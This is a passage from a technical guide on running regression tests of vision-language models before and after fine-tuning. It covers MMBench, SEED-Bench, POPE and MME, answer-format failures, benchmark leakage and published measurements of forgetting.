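| InternLM-XComposer2 | 83.8% | 79.1% | −4.7 |
| OpenFlamingo v2 | 36.7% | 2.6% | −34.1 |

OpenFlamingo v2 seemed to have some ability when scored on a single pass, but almost none of its correct answers stayed correct when the options were reordered. GPT-4V scored 1.3 points higher than InternLM-XComposer2 on a single pass but 4.8 points lower under CircularEval. Most of LLaVA-1.5-7B's correct answers were stable, however. If its answers in the four passes had been independent, its 73.7% accuracy on one pass would have fallen to about 30% on all four.

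CircularEval also magnifies some effects of fine-tuning. Suppose a tuned model starts to favour the letter A because A was often correct in its training data. On one question in ten, it now gets one of the four option orders wrong. Its average single-pass accuracy falls by 2.5 points, but its CircularEval score falls by 10. The larger drop reflects less consistent answers, which don't necessarily mean that the model has become worse at perceiving images.

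Refusals matter less on MMBench than on MME. GPT-4V declined to answer in 1.8% of passes, and 74% of the questions it refused were about celebrities. If it had answered every refused question correctly, its test score would have risen only from 74.3% to 76.2%.

The MMBench score also depends heavily on the language model inside the VLM. LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 66.9% on the test set. A version with the same vision encoder and image training data but a stronger language model, InternLM2-20B, scored 72.3%. A drop on MMBench after fine-tuning could therefore come from damage to the language model, even if the vision encoder stayed frozen.

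### SEED-Bench: questions written by a language model

*SEED-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is much larger than the other two. It has 19,242 four-option questions in 12 dimensions, nine for still images and three for video.

| Dimension | Questions | Example of what it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Scene understanding | 3,158 | What the weather is like |
| Instance identity | 1,831 | What kind of animal is visible |
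| Instance attributes | 4,649 | What a table is made of |
| Instance location | 978 | Where in the room the dog is |
| Instance counting | 2,447 | How many people there are |
| Spatial relation | 657 | Where a tree is relative to a house |
| Instance interaction | 97 | What a player and a referee are doing |
| Visual reasoning | 331 | Why people are standing around an engine |
| Text recognition | 85 | What a sign warns about |
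| Action recognition (video) | 1,740 | What someone is doing with an object |
| Action prediction (video) | 2,077 | What will happen next |
| Procedure understanding (video) | 1,192 | The order of steps in a kitchen |

The paper's text gives 4,649 as the number of questions about location, but this appears to be a mistake, since that is the number of questions about attributes. The paper's results fit a count of 978 instead. The model VideoChat got 39.98% of the location questions right, which matches 391 correct answers out of 978, and no whole number of correct answers out of 4,649 rounds to that percentage.

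Li, Wang and colleagues based the image questions on captioned photographs from the web. They ran several vision programs on each photograph to caption it, describe individual objects and extract any text. They gave this information to ChatGPT, or to GPT-4 for visual reasoning, and asked for questions with one correct option and three similar wrong ones. Because the language models never received the photographs, the questions can only cover what vision programs from 2023 or earlier could detect, which probably leaves out a lot of fine detail.

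The team then removed questions that could be answered without the picture. They gave the text alone to three language models and dropped the 5.52% of questions that all three answered correctly. Finally, human annotators chose the correct option for each remaining question, assigned it to a dimension, and discarded it if it had no correct answer or more than one. The process for the video questions was shorter. Their correct answers came from existing human labels for the videos, and ChatGPT wrote only the wrong options.

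SEED-Bench does not require the model to write down a letter. The scoring program calculates how likely the model is to produce the words of each option after seeing the image and the question, and takes the likeliest option as the answer. For an option made up of the tokens w₁, w₂ and w₃,

score = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + log P(w₃ | w₁, w₂)

where every probability also depends on the image and the question. Take the question of where the dog is. Suppose the model gives "on" a probability of 0.6, then "the" 0.9, and then "rug" 0.5 or "chair" 0.2. "On the rug" has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.27, and "on the chair" has 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.108. The program picks the rug, even if the model, left to itself, would have written a paragraph about the dog.

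Likelihood scoring isn't affected by the order of the options and doesn't penalize a wordy model. But the tester needs access to the model's probabilities, and each extra token lowers an option's total likelihood, which penalizes long options unless the program corrects for length. Many later users ask for a letter instead, as LLaVA's scripts do. The two methods can give different scores for the same model, so the base and tuned models need to be scored with the same one. Using both can help identify a format failure, in which the likelihood score holds steady while the letter score drops.

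The overall score is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, so the dimensions with the most questions dominate it. Most papers leave out the video questions and report only the image subset. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) and *OccamToken* (2026), a paper on making VLMs faster, both do this. The image subset has 14,233 questions, of which about a third test attributes and 0.6% test text recognition.

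Copies of SEED-Bench vary in size. *radio-llava* (2025), which adapts LLaVA to radio astronomy, reports 17,990 questions in its copy. The missing questions are probably about video. *SEED-Bench-2* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2023) took 1,509 clips from a collection of everyday actions that had supplied 1,740 for the first version. It has 24,371 questions in 27 dimensions. It also uses four other datasets to enlarge the text recognition set, which makes it a better choice for a project that depends on reading.

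### How much a model can answer without the image

A benchmark question can reveal a loss of visual ability only if answering it requires the image. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) found that many benchmark questions can be answered without the image. One is about the capital of Nebraska, which a language model can answer from its text training. Another is about the shape of "the round dirt circle", where the wording gives the answer.

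The team tested 16 VLMs with and without the images, and also tested the language model inside each one as it was before any training on images. Among the benchmarks were the dev set of the original MMBench and the image subset of SEED-Bench:

| Model and benchmark | Language model alone | VLM without images | VLM with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, MMBench | 10.3% | 19.5% | 65.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, SEED-Bench | 32.6% | 37.5% | 65.6% |
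| GPT-4V, MMBench | 12.2% | 17.6% | 69.6% |
| GPT-4V, SEED-Bench | 10.1% | 28.4% | 71.6% |
| Monkey-Chat, MMBench | 8.4% | 15.6% | 71.0% |
| Monkey-Chat, SEED-Bench | 7.6% | 36.1% | 69.1% |

Random guessing would score about 24% on SEED-Bench and, because of CircularEval, almost nothing on MMBench. LLaVA-1.5-7B therefore scored about 13 points above chance on SEED-Bench and nearly 20 points above chance on MMBench without being given any images.

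The paper defines two measures from these columns:

multimodal gain = (VLM with images) − (VLM without images)

multimodal leakage = (VLM without images) − (language model alone), or zero if this is negative

Gain is meant to show how much the images help, and leakage how many of the test questions the VLM memorised during its training on images. Averaged over the 16 models, gain was 50.1 points on MMBench and 33.7 on SEED-Bench, and leakage was 8.9 points on MMBench and 11.1 on SEED-Bench.

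The paper takes MMBench's large gain as a sign that its questions resemble the models' training data. A simpler explanation is that CircularEval removes most lucky guesses, which lowers the score without images and so increases the gain.

The leakage figure for SEED-Bench is probably too high. Monkey-Chat's language model scored 7.6% on its own, far below chance, which suggests that it often refused to answer or replied in a form that the scoring program could not read. The same language model scored 32.6% after seeing two worked examples. Using that score cuts Monkey-Chat's leakage from 28.5 points to 3.5, and the same correction cuts Sphinx-X-MoE's from 26.4 to 4.1. The remaining leakage may not come from memorised questions, since training on images also teaches a model what photographs usually contain. For example, a model that has learned that most tables are wooden will often guess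 a table's material correctly.

That does not rule out leakage. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025) point out in *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* that recent models learn from huge, undisclosed collections of web data, so researchers can only look for leaked questions after training. Since most of MMBench comes from the internet, some of it may well be in those collections.

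The filters in the two benchmarks reduced the problem but did not remove it. The three language models that screened SEED-Bench were weak by later standards, and a question was kept if even one of them got it wrong. In the original SEED-Bench tests, language models without images scored between 26.75% and 28.50%, barely above chance. By 2024, the larger Qwen1.5-72B scored 40.7% on the image subset after seeing two examples. The 2024 revision of MMBench seems to have done better, as GPT-4 scored only 2.9% on its test set without images. However, GPT-4 was one of the models used for filtering, which biases its score downward, and other language models may score higher.

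The 2024 study also produced its own benchmark, MMStar. The team began with 22,401 questions from six benchmarks, including MMBench and SEED-Bench, and kept the 11,607 that at most two of eight language models could answer from the text alone. Three experts then selected 1,500 that needed the picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 30.3% on MMStar, about six points above chance, compared with 65% on MMBench. Blind guessing doesn't explain the whole difference, because MMStar's questions are also harder in other ways.

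Later work shows the same weakness in other benchmarks. *MMGist* (2026) gave five recent models, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, only the text of several tests. They scored 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a set of university-level questions. As language models learn more, they will presumably be able to answer more and more questions without the images.

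Fine-tuning can make a model better at guessing answers without the images. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) trained a language model on the text of some of a benchmark's questions and tested it on the others, always without images. This raised the score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, which builds its questions from templates. On MMMU, where the questions depend more on knowledge, the model learned little. A language model wrote SEED-Bench's questions from a small set of fixed instructions, so they may contain similar patterns, although they don't follow strict templates. A model fine-tuned on data with the same patterns could get better at guessing while its vision got worse, so its total score might not change.

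Testing the base and tuned models both with and without images helps show what kind of ability was lost. Suppose the base model scores 66% on SEED-Bench with images and 38% without. If the tuned model scores 62% and 38%, it has probably become worse at using the picture. If it scores 62% and 34%, the loss is more likely to be in its general knowledge or its handling of multiple-choice questions. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) tests each question in four ways: complete, without the image, without the question, and with the options alone. The options-only test detects questions whose options reveal the answer.

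### How much room is left

Models scored close to the maximum on parts of these benchmarks from the start. On MME's existence subtask, five of the 30 models in the 2023 paper scored 195 out of 200, missing one question out of 60. The cognition subtasks left far more room for improvement, with a best total of 517.14 out of 800.

Scores on SEED-Bench and MMBench rose quickly. The best model in the first SEED-Bench comparison, in July 2023, got 58.76% of the image questions right. By March 2024, LLaVA-NeXT had reached 75.8%. On MMBench, the best test score in the 2024 revision was 78.1%, from a model with 7 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a 2025 model less than half that size, scored 77.5% before its fine-tuning in *TARS*, though the two results may not come from the same version of the benchmark. Larger models from 2025 and 2026 very likely have even less room to improve. Ravishankara and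 Persad Maharaj describe models such as Gemini 3 Pro as rapidly saturating reasoning benchmarks in general.

A saturated benchmark is a bigger problem when ranking new models than when checking for regressions, because a model that scores 95% still has plenty of room to fall. But as with POPE, most of the questions are easy for such a model, so its score may not drop until the damage to its vision is severe.

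## Running the test before and after fine-tuning

For a regression check to work, fine-tuning must be the only difference between the two runs. A new software version, a reworded question or a different way of parsing the answers can change a score as much as a real loss would. Much of the work is therefore keeping these constant, and the rest is finding out why a score fell.

### Run the base model first

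Testers should run the base model themselves, even if its scores have been published, because papers often report different measurements under the same name. *ChatVLA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists an MME score of 1510.7 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, while *LMMs-Eval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists 1859.0. The lower figure is almost certainly the perception total, and the higher one perception plus cognition. Anyone who took 1859.0 as the baseline and then measured only perception would record a false loss of about 350 points. MMBench scores can mislead in a similar way, because the public leaderboard of Duan and colleagues averages results from the English and Chinese test sets.

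Published scores are still a good way to check the setup. If the base model scores within a point or so of a published result obtained with the same settings, the installation probably works. VLMEvalKit's documentation also recommends running `vlmutil check` before a long run to confirm that a model can answer at all.

Both models should go through the same code. VLMEvalKit allows model-specific prompts for some benchmarks, so a base model loaded under its official name and a tuned model loaded through a generic wrapper may receive different prompts. The toolkit can also reuse saved answers from an earlier run. It is safest to load both models the same way and change only the path to the weights and the name under which the answers are stored.

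### Keep the settings fixed

The two main open toolkits are VLMEvalKit and lmms-eval. Either will do, as long as the same version runs both models. LMMs-Eval's release notes for version 0.4 give the scores of the same models under versions 0.3 and 0.4. They also compare two ways of running a model: ordinary PyTorch code and vLLM, a program that makes models answer faster. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with no training of any kind between the runs:

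| Test | 0.3, PyTorch | 0.4, PyTorch | 0.3, vLLM | 0.4, vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME perception | 1520.52 | 1534.44 | 1521.87 | 1515.25 |
| MME cognition | 630 | 614.28 | 613.57 | 619.64 |
| MathVerse (mathematics with diagrams) | 36.22 | 33.43 | 30.28 | 31.78 |
| MIA-Bench (following detailed instructions) | 77.98 | 80.85 | 53.83 | 55.15 |

The notes describe performance as consistent, which is true for most of the 13 scores they list. LLaVA-OneVision-7B got exactly the same MME scores in both versions. But Qwen2.5-VL-3B lost nearly 16 points on MME cognition and almost 3 on MathVerse from the upgrade alone. Both drops are larger than the two points the same model lost on MMBench after real training in *TARS*. Switching to vLLM lowered the MIA-Bench score by about 25 points. A team that tested its base model in PyTorch and its tuned model in vLLM could easily mistake that drop for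 an effect of training.

Later versions of the evaluation software can also change the input. According to its version notes, LMMs-Eval 0.7 removed the separate class for running Qwen3-VL through an online interface, and users must now choose the message format with an option. Someone who upgraded between the two runs and forgot the option might send the tuned model its questions in a different format from the one used before fine-tuning.

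The wording of the prompt has to stay the same too. A single added instruction raised LLaVA-1.5's MME score by 127 points, and a familiar phrasing more than halved PaliGemma's rate of false "yes" answers. One wording is enough for the main comparison, but a second or third will show whether a drop depends on the wording. *Promptception* (2025) tested 61 types of prompt on ten models and could supply alternatives.

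The chat template is harder to settle. It marks where the user's message begins and ends, and often includes a standing instruction at the top. Zhang and colleagues use each model's own template, which is sensible for a base model, but a tuned model may have learned a new one. For example, the robot models in *TwinBrainVLA* are trained with an opening line that describes them as a helpful robot brain. The main comparison should use the base model's template for both models, so that only the weights differ. A second run of the tuned model, using the template it will have in deployment, shows how it will perform for its users.

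Image resolution matters most for reading text and recognizing small objects. Teams often shrink images during fine-tuning to save memory, and if the smaller limit stays in the tuned model's settings file, the tuned model will be tested on lower-resolution images than the base model was. Decoding should be greedy, meaning that the model always picks the most likely next token. The limit on answer length should leave room for a model that now gives an explanation before its answer, since the output may otherwise be cut off before the answer appears.

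The last setting is the scoring method. SEED-Bench, for example, can be scored by comparing the likelihoods the model assigns to the answer options or by reading the letter in its reply. Zhang and colleagues think neither method is best, and that the important thing is to use the same one before and after fine-tuning.

### Save every answer and test several checkpoints

A total score doesn't show why it changed, so both runs should store every question, the model's full reply and the mark it received. lmms-eval does this with its `--log_samples` option. A tester can then list the questions that went from right to wrong, apply corrected labels such as RePOPE's, or try a different scoring rule without running the models again. The tester can also compare the two runs statistically, question by question, which lmms-eval has supported since the version described in LMMs-Eval's *lmms eval 0.6*.

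It is worth testing several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training, because damage rarely grows at a steady rate. In the EMT study, one epoch on CIFAR-100 improved LLaVA's results on other photographs, but three epochs ruined some of those results. Testing only the final model would have missed the better one from two epochs earlier.

Running all four benchmarks on every checkpoint takes time, and Zhang and colleagues built a reduced set of tests for this situation. It keeps a sample of each large benchmark's questions, chosen so that their images and wording represent the rest. Across six versions of LLaVA, scores on the reduced SEED-Bench correlated at 0.87 with scores on the full one. Scores on the reduced MME matched the full scores so poorly that they kept the whole test. The reduced set is good enough to find where in training something went wrong,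 but the final comparison should use all the questions.

### Wrong answers and unreadable ones

When a score drops, the tester needs to know whether the model lost an ability or just stopped answering in the expected form. *SEFE* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2025) calls the first essential forgetting and the second superficial forgetting. If a multiple-choice question asks for a letter, a wrong letter may indicate essential forgetting, while writing out the correct option in words or giving the coordinates of a box in the picture is a format failure.

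Their experiment shows how much of a large drop in score can come from answering in the wrong format. They trained LLaVA-1.5 on eight tasks in turn and then tested it on all eight. One task was ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and a later one, OCR-VQA, required a word or phrase as the answer. After full fine-tuning on all eight tasks, the model scored 2.95% on ScienceQA, far worse than guessing. They then repeated the training with a fifth of each task's examples rewritten in other answer formats, such as yes/no and multiple choice, without adding any examples, and the model scored 74.50%. With LoRA, the same change raised the score from 54.05% to 74.45%.

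Chen and colleagues accept that the rewritten examples may have slightly reduced real forgetting as well as preserving the answer format. But a few rewritten questions about other subjects seem unlikely to have taught the model enough science to raise its score by 70 points. The rewriting did not help on a task that asks for box coordinates, where full fine-tuning scored 0.00% with and without it. None of the added answer styles used coordinates, so this result doesn't show whether the model forgot how to do the task or only lost the answer format.

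The model in this experiment had not yet had LLaVA's usual training in following instructions, which probably made the drift worse. *Continual Instruction Tuning for Large Multimodal Models* (2023) suggests the same cause for a similar effect. After training on captions that mention written words, its model described writing on objects that had none. After training on a dataset with short answers, it gave short descriptions. According to the paper, the answers were still roughly correct, but describing writing that isn't there is a factual error, so a drift in format can also make answers less accurate.

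### How well answer extraction works

Scoring programs reduce the problem by trying to interpret untidy replies. VLMEvalKit first looks for an exact match with the letter or text of an option. If that fails, it can use a language model to pick the option closest to the reply. It can do the same for yes/no questions.

For MMBench, Liu and colleagues measured how much this second step matters. They ran each model once through the questions and scored the replies first by fixed rules alone, then with GPT-4's help on the ones that the rules could not read:

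| Model | Replies readable by rule | Accuracy by rule alone | Added by GPT-4 | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualGLM-6B | 64.8% | 39.9% | +23.2 | 63.1% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 77.4% | 64.5% | +15.0 | 79.5% |
| MiniGPT4-7B | 85.7% | 47.9% | +8.8 | 56.7% |
| GPT-4V | 91.8% | 81.5% | +3.6 | 85.1% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 97.5% | 81.8% | +0.8 | 82.6% |

Rule-based matching could not extract an answer from 35.2% of VisualGLM's replies. When GPT-4 extracted the answers from those replies, about two thirds were correct, compared with about 62% of the replies the rules could parse. The replies that the rules couldn't parse were therefore no less accurate than the rest, and scoring by rules alone would have missed more than a third of VisualGLM's correct answers. OpenFlamingo v2, by contrast, followed the format almost perfectly but had one of the worst scores in the comparison.

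The extractor also makes mistakes. Liu and colleagues asked volunteers to interpret about 420 of the replies that the rules had failed on. GPT-4 chose the same option as the volunteers in 91.5% of cases, and GPT-3.5-Turbo in around 85%. In a regression check, these errors can occur almost entirely in one model's results. If the extractor has an error rate of 8.5% and handles 1% of the base model's replies and 35% of the tuned model's, it will misread about 0.1% of the base model's answers and 3% of the tuned model's. Not every misreading changes a mark, but together they could create or hide a drop of a point or two. Both runs also have to use the same version of the same extractor model.

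A simple precaution is to report two scores for each model, a strict one that uses only the rules and a lenient one that includes the extractor. Suppose the base model gets 66% on both, and the tuned model gets 48% on the strict score and 63% on the lenient one. Of the 18 points the tuned model seems to have lost, about 15 come from formatting and three from wrong answers. The formatting errors still matter if another program will read the model's output, but they need a different fix from the wrong answers.

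### A POPE score of 0.04%

Training on robot movements has produced the largest drops. In *TwinBrainVLA*, Qwen3-VL-4B's POPE score fell from 88.87% to 0.04% after this training. Random guessing would get half of POPE's questions right, so interpreting the 0.04% requires knowing what it measures. The paper does not specify whether it is accuracy or F1, or which toolkit produced it.

If the figure is accuracy over POPE's 9,000 questions, the model got four right. A model that couldn't use the images but still answered yes or no would get about 4,500 right. To score this low with valid answers, a model would have to recognise nearly every object and then give the opposite answer. The program must therefore have failed to read almost all of the replies.

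If the figure is F1, there is another possibility, because a model that says no to everything has an F1 of zero. With one correct "yes", no false alarms and 4,499 missed objects,

F1 = 2 × 1 / (2 × 1 + 0 + 4,499) = 0.04%

The same score could come from unreadable replies or from a model that nearly always says no. The score also depends on the scoring program. One that counts every reply without a "no" as a "yes" would give gibberish an F1 of 66.7%.

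On either reading, the tuned model had become useless for answering POPE's questions. The score can't show that the model no longer recognises objects, so the paper goes too far in concluding that such training effectively erases the original model's abilities. Robot-only training doesn't reward a model for producing words, so the model could stop answering questions long before it lost the ability to recognise objects.

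Zhou and colleagues found some support for this view. Their model also fell to zero on every benchmark after training on robot data alone, and it answered questions only with what they call "murmuring". When the robot data included short, formulaic sentences explaining each movement, the model kept part of its score, even though those sentences had little to do with the benchmarks. They call the effect spurious forgetting.

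But the recovery was far from complete. DiffusionVLA, a robot model trained with such sentences, scored 186.5 on MME, while Qwen2-VL-2B, the ordinary VLM in the same comparison, scored 1872.0. Random guessing would score 1,050 on the full test, and always answering yes would score 700. A result below both means that many of DiffusionVLA's replies were still unreadable, so the score is a poor measure of how much the model could see.

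A common remedy is to mix general image questions into the specialised data. *TwinBrainVLA* tried this with equal amounts of robot data and general data. Scores on POPE, SEED-Bench, MME and ScienceQA still fell steeply as training went on, and the paper concludes that mixing "merely mitigates the symptoms". This drop is more worrying than the 0.04% because a model that practises answering questions throughout training is less likely to forget the format, so its falling scores are better evidence of real damage.

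Zhou and colleagues had a somewhat better result with three parts robot data to one part general data. Of their three kinds of training, this one preserved the most benchmark performance, but the model became much worse at controlling the robot. The two studies used different models and data, so they don't show how well mixing works in general. They are still a reason to run the full check on a model trained with mixed data instead of assuming the mixture has protected it.

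### Finding the cause of a drop

The easiest step is to read fifty of the answers that went from right to wrong, which will usually reveal a format failure within minutes. VLMEvalKit's Lite version has a browser that shows each reply beside its image. Typical signs are words instead of the requested letter, empty replies, and labels from the tuning data. One of Chen and colleagues' models, asked for a number, replied "Maillot", a category in the image collection used to fine-tune it.

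Next, the tester should count each model's readable replies, unreadable replies and refusals. Refusals should be counted separately because they may reflect a rule about what the model should answer. Counting every refused question as correct, as Liu and colleagues did for GPT-4V, shows the most that refusals could have lowered a model's score. If the tuned model still scores well below the base model after both scores are adjusted this way, refusals are not the main cause of the drop.

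If the model answers a question about magnets with the coordinates of a box, language-model extraction can't show whether it could have answered correctly. Likelihood scoring, the original SEED-Bench method, can reveal more. For POPE, the program compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word, even if the model would have produced something else. When the strict score has collapsed but the likelihood score is close to the base model's, the model still has the ability. A tuned model that favours "yes" on every question still has some information about the picture if it favours "yes" more strongly when the object is present. A likelihood score near 50% is less conclusive, since the training may have disturbed the link between the model's representation of the picture and those two words.

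The tester can also repeat the required format in the prompt, for example by ending each question with "Answer with one word, yes or no", or by showing a worked example first. The base model needs the same change, because it may improve too. If only the tuned model improves, its gain is an estimate of how much it lost to format failures. If it doesn't improve, format may still be the cause, because heavily tuned models often ignore such instructions. Chen and colleagues' model failed questions that told it to reply with a letter.

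The test that requires the most resources is to retrain the tuned model briefly on examples that teach it the answer format but nothing about images. For yes/no answers, these could be questions such as "Is seven greater than three?" The base model should get the same extra training for comparison. If a few hundred examples bring most of the score back, the model had kept the ability. Ordinary image questions would spoil the test, because a recovery could then come from new learning. ChatVLA presents this difficulty. Zhou and colleagues trained it on robot data first and on general image data afterwards, and it scores 69.0 on MMBench, against 74.9 for Qwen2-VL-2B. Its score may reflect both ability that survived the robot training and ability that the model learned again.

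If the score stays low through all of these steps, the tester should treat the loss as real. It may not be permanent, though, because training on a different task sometimes restores part of an ability that seemed lost.

### When the tuning data resembles the test

A format failure makes a tuned model look worse than it is, but overlap between the tuning data and a benchmark can make it look better. POPE and four of MME's subtasks use photographs from COCO. If the specialised data includes COCO images, the model gets extra practice with COCO's 80 kinds of object and the scenes they appear in. If the data includes many yes/no questions, even about X-rays or circuit boards, the model gets practice at replying in one word and may change how readily it says yes. Either kind of data could raise a POPE or MME score without any broader improvement.

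Practice on COCO scenes during fine-tuning can hide a loss of visual ability. Suppose the practice corrects 60 of the base model's mistakes on 3,000 POPE questions, but weaker vision makes the model miss 60 others that it used to get right. Its accuracy will not change. The practice helps less on scenes unlike COCO's, and users will notice only the weaker vision there.

Such overlap is common. Zhang and colleagues compared LLaVA's training data with more than 20 benchmarks and found overlaps of over 20% for several, including COCO, GQA and VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs. LLaVA had trained on the training portions of all three. In a regression check, overlap with the base model's original training data matters less because it affects the scores both before and after fine-tuning. The distortion comes mainly from overlap added by the fine-tuning data.

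Their search method is a reasonable place to start. They search text for identical runs of eight words. They convert each image into a sequence of 32 codes and search for runs of eight matching codes, which correspond to about a quarter of the picture. But they ignore any phrase that occurs more than ten times in the training data, which removes meaningless matches but would also remove a stock question that appears thousands of times. Anyone checking for overlap with POPE or MME should therefore count the yes/no questions separately, along with the share whose answer is yes.

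Mixing general data into the training creates the same problem. The general data in Zhou and colleagues' experiment was 54,000 image-text pairs from LLaVA, whose training data includes COCO. If such a mixture keeps a POPE score high, part of the reason may be that the model trained on COCO images, which POPE also uses.

Removing the overlapping examples is the cleanest solution, though a small project may not be able to spare them. Another option is to use results that the overlap cannot easily affect, such as MME's subtasks that do not use COCO, or DASH-B, whose pictures come from the wider web. A third is to train a separate copy of the base model on only the overlapping examples. If that copy gains two points on POPE and the fully tuned model's score doesn't change, the rest of the training may have lowered the score by about two points. This estimate is rough, because the effects of different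 training data don't simply add up, but it is better than assuming from the unchanged score that nothing was lost.

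## How large the losses have been in published tests

Published losses range from under one point to almost the entire score. The difference between the training answers and those the model would normally give predicts the loss better than how much the model learns, which is a poor predictor. Hardly any of these studies ran all four benchmarks, so much of the evidence comes from one or two of the four alongside other tests.

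### Small losses from personal concepts and object grounding

In *MC-LLaVA*, An, Yang and colleagues (2024) taught LLaVA-1.5-13B to recognise several particular characters or objects at once, using ten pictures of each. POPE scores fell from 0.87 to 0.86 in the random and popular settings and from 0.86 to 0.85 in the adversarial setting. MMBench fell from 0.68 to 0.67.

Like Yo'LLaVA, this method freezes all the original weights. Training changes only a few new tokens that describe each concept and the output weights that let the model produce the concept's name. Without the descriptions in the prompt, the model would work almost exactly as before, so the small drop may come from the longer prompt rather than from forgetting. The size of the drop is also uncertain because the scores are rounded. A fall from 0.87 to 0.86 could be anything from almost zero to nearly two points.

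Training a model to locate objects has had a similarly small effect. In *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the RefCOCO datasets, in which the model has to find the object that a phrase describes. Ordinary training on these alone lowered accuracy in POPE's popular setting from 86.77% to 86.30%. They take this as a sign of weaker grounding, the link between the model's words and the right part of the picture. The difference is only 14 answers out of 3,000, which is weak evidence. Still, a loss is more surprising than a small gain would have been, because RefCOCO and POPE both use COCO photographs.

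Their remedy adds a second training objective. If part of the picture shows a cat, the model's internal vector for that part should predict the word "cat", and the vectors for other parts should not. With this objective, the RefCOCO model scored 87.90% on POPE. In a separate experiment, ordinary training of the base model on about 160,000 yes/no questions about COCO photographs, written in POPE's style, raised the score to 90.50%. With the same base model and ordinary training objective, the score fell by half a point or rose by nearly four, depending on how closely the training data resembled the test.

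### Five new skills and eight general benchmarks

The most detailed measurements come from Zhu and colleagues' study of attention and feed-forward layers. The training covered five skills: identifying birds, counting objects, answering questions about medical images, reading text in photographs and telling the time from a clock. After each round, they ran eight general benchmarks: SEED-Bench, MMStar, ScienceQA, RealWorldQA (everyday scenes), AI2D (diagrams), ChartQA (charts), DocVQA (documents) and InfoVQA (infographics).

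In the simplest experiment, they trained LLaVA-OneVision-7B on one skill at a time, always starting from the base model and going through the data once. These are the changes in percentage points:

| Skill | Training examples | New skill, all weights trained | General average, all weights trained | New skill, attention only | General average, attention only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 5,994 | +37.0 | +0.1 | +31.8 | +0.3 |
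| Counting | 36,140 | +19.0 | −9.0 | +15.2 | −0.2 |
| Medical images | 19,654 | +27.4 | −0.9 | +14.4 | −0.3 |
| Reading text | 34,602 | +3.4 | −0.7 | +3.5 | +0.3 |
| Clocks | 11,520 | +79.8 | −5.4 | +56.0 | −0.1 |

Fine-tuning on bird questions caused no loss elsewhere, even though the model improved by 37 points on them. Fine-tuning on counting produced roughly half that improvement and lowered scores elsewhere by nine points. The answer format probably explains much of this difference. The bird questions were multiple choice, a format that several general benchmarks also use, while the counting and clock tasks trained the model to answer with numbers.

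The team then trained models on all five skills in sequence, without showing them any earlier material again. The table follows LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL-7B through the sequence, with all weights trained:

| Stage | LLaVA-OneVision, general average | LLaVA-OneVision, SEED-Bench | Qwen2.5-VL, general average | Qwen2.5-VL, SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 76.4 | 72.4 | 77.9 | 74.1 |
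| After birds | 76.5 | 72.6 | 70.0 | 72.0 |
| After counting | 62.7 | 71.7 | 15.3 | 0.0 |
| After medical images | 73.9 | 70.3 | 50.8 | 24.6 |
| After reading text | 74.1 | 71.6 | 71.5 | 68.9 |
| After clocks | 65.5 | 65.9 | 60.4 | 63.7 |

Fine-tuning on counting did the most damage to both models, but SEED-Bench understated the damage to LLaVA-OneVision and apparently overstated it for Qwen2.5-VL. LLaVA-OneVision lost less than a point on SEED-Bench while its score on science diagrams fell from 81.4% to 57.9%. Qwen2.5-VL scored zero on SEED-Bench, where guessing would get about a quarter of the questions right, so its replies must have been almost entirely unusable. After fine-tuning on two more tasks, it scored 68.9%. Neither task taught the range of skills that SEED-Bench tests, so most of the ability had evidently survived the training on counting.

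Qwen2.5-VL also got worse at counting during its counting training, from 55.6% to 50.6%, which suggests the training itself went badly. One possible reason is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. It was 2 × 10⁻⁵ for Qwen2.5-VL, four times the rate for LLaVA-OneVision's language model.

### Why counting did so much damage

Zhu and colleagues blamed the bias towards numbers mentioned earlier. To measure it, they had each model caption the same 100 pictures at different points in training. At every step of a caption, they recorded the highest probability that the model gave to any of 38 number tokens, such as "2" or "three". They averaged these values over each caption and then over all the captions:

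number bias = average over captions of [average over positions of max p(number token | image, caption so far)]

If the three steps of a very short caption had values of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.30, for example, that caption's bias would be 0.11.

Models with a higher number bias did worse on the general benchmarks, with a rank correlation of −0.84. The bias also appeared in captions. After fine-tuning on counting, one model described a picture of footwear as "There are 2 boots that are grey and orange." It recognised the objects and their colours but turned the description into a count.

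The correlation alone is weak evidence, because longer training could both increase the bias and do other damage. Freezing some of the weights is a better test. Each feed-forward block has two matrices, called gate and up, that detect features, and a third, called down, that writes the result into the running sum from which the model chooses its next word. When the team froze the down matrices, the average general loss over three orderings of the five skills shrank from 15.7 points to 2.1, while the average gain on each new skill fell only from 31.1 points to 30.5. Freezing the last five of the language model's 28 layers, where most of the shift in output arose, also prevented much of the drop that followed training on counting.

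This account also explains the recovery. Medical questions need varied answers in words, so training on them made the model less likely to answer with numbers again. As that bias fell, the general scores rose. Training on birds after counting had a similar effect, so the order of the tasks was not essential.

However, LLaVA-OneVision's average recovered only partly, to 73.9%, and its SEED-Bench score fell another 1.4 points while most of the other scores improved. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the medical task introduced a smaller bias of its own. The model may also have lost some real ability, and the number probe can't distinguish that from bias.

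The choice of layers mattered in all three model families they tested. These are the changes in the general average after all five skills:

| Part trained | LLaVA-OneVision | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | −27.4 | −32.0 | −17.5 |
| Language model | −23.3 | −35.9 | −24.6 |
| Feed-forward blocks | −15.7 | −16.3 | −10.9 |
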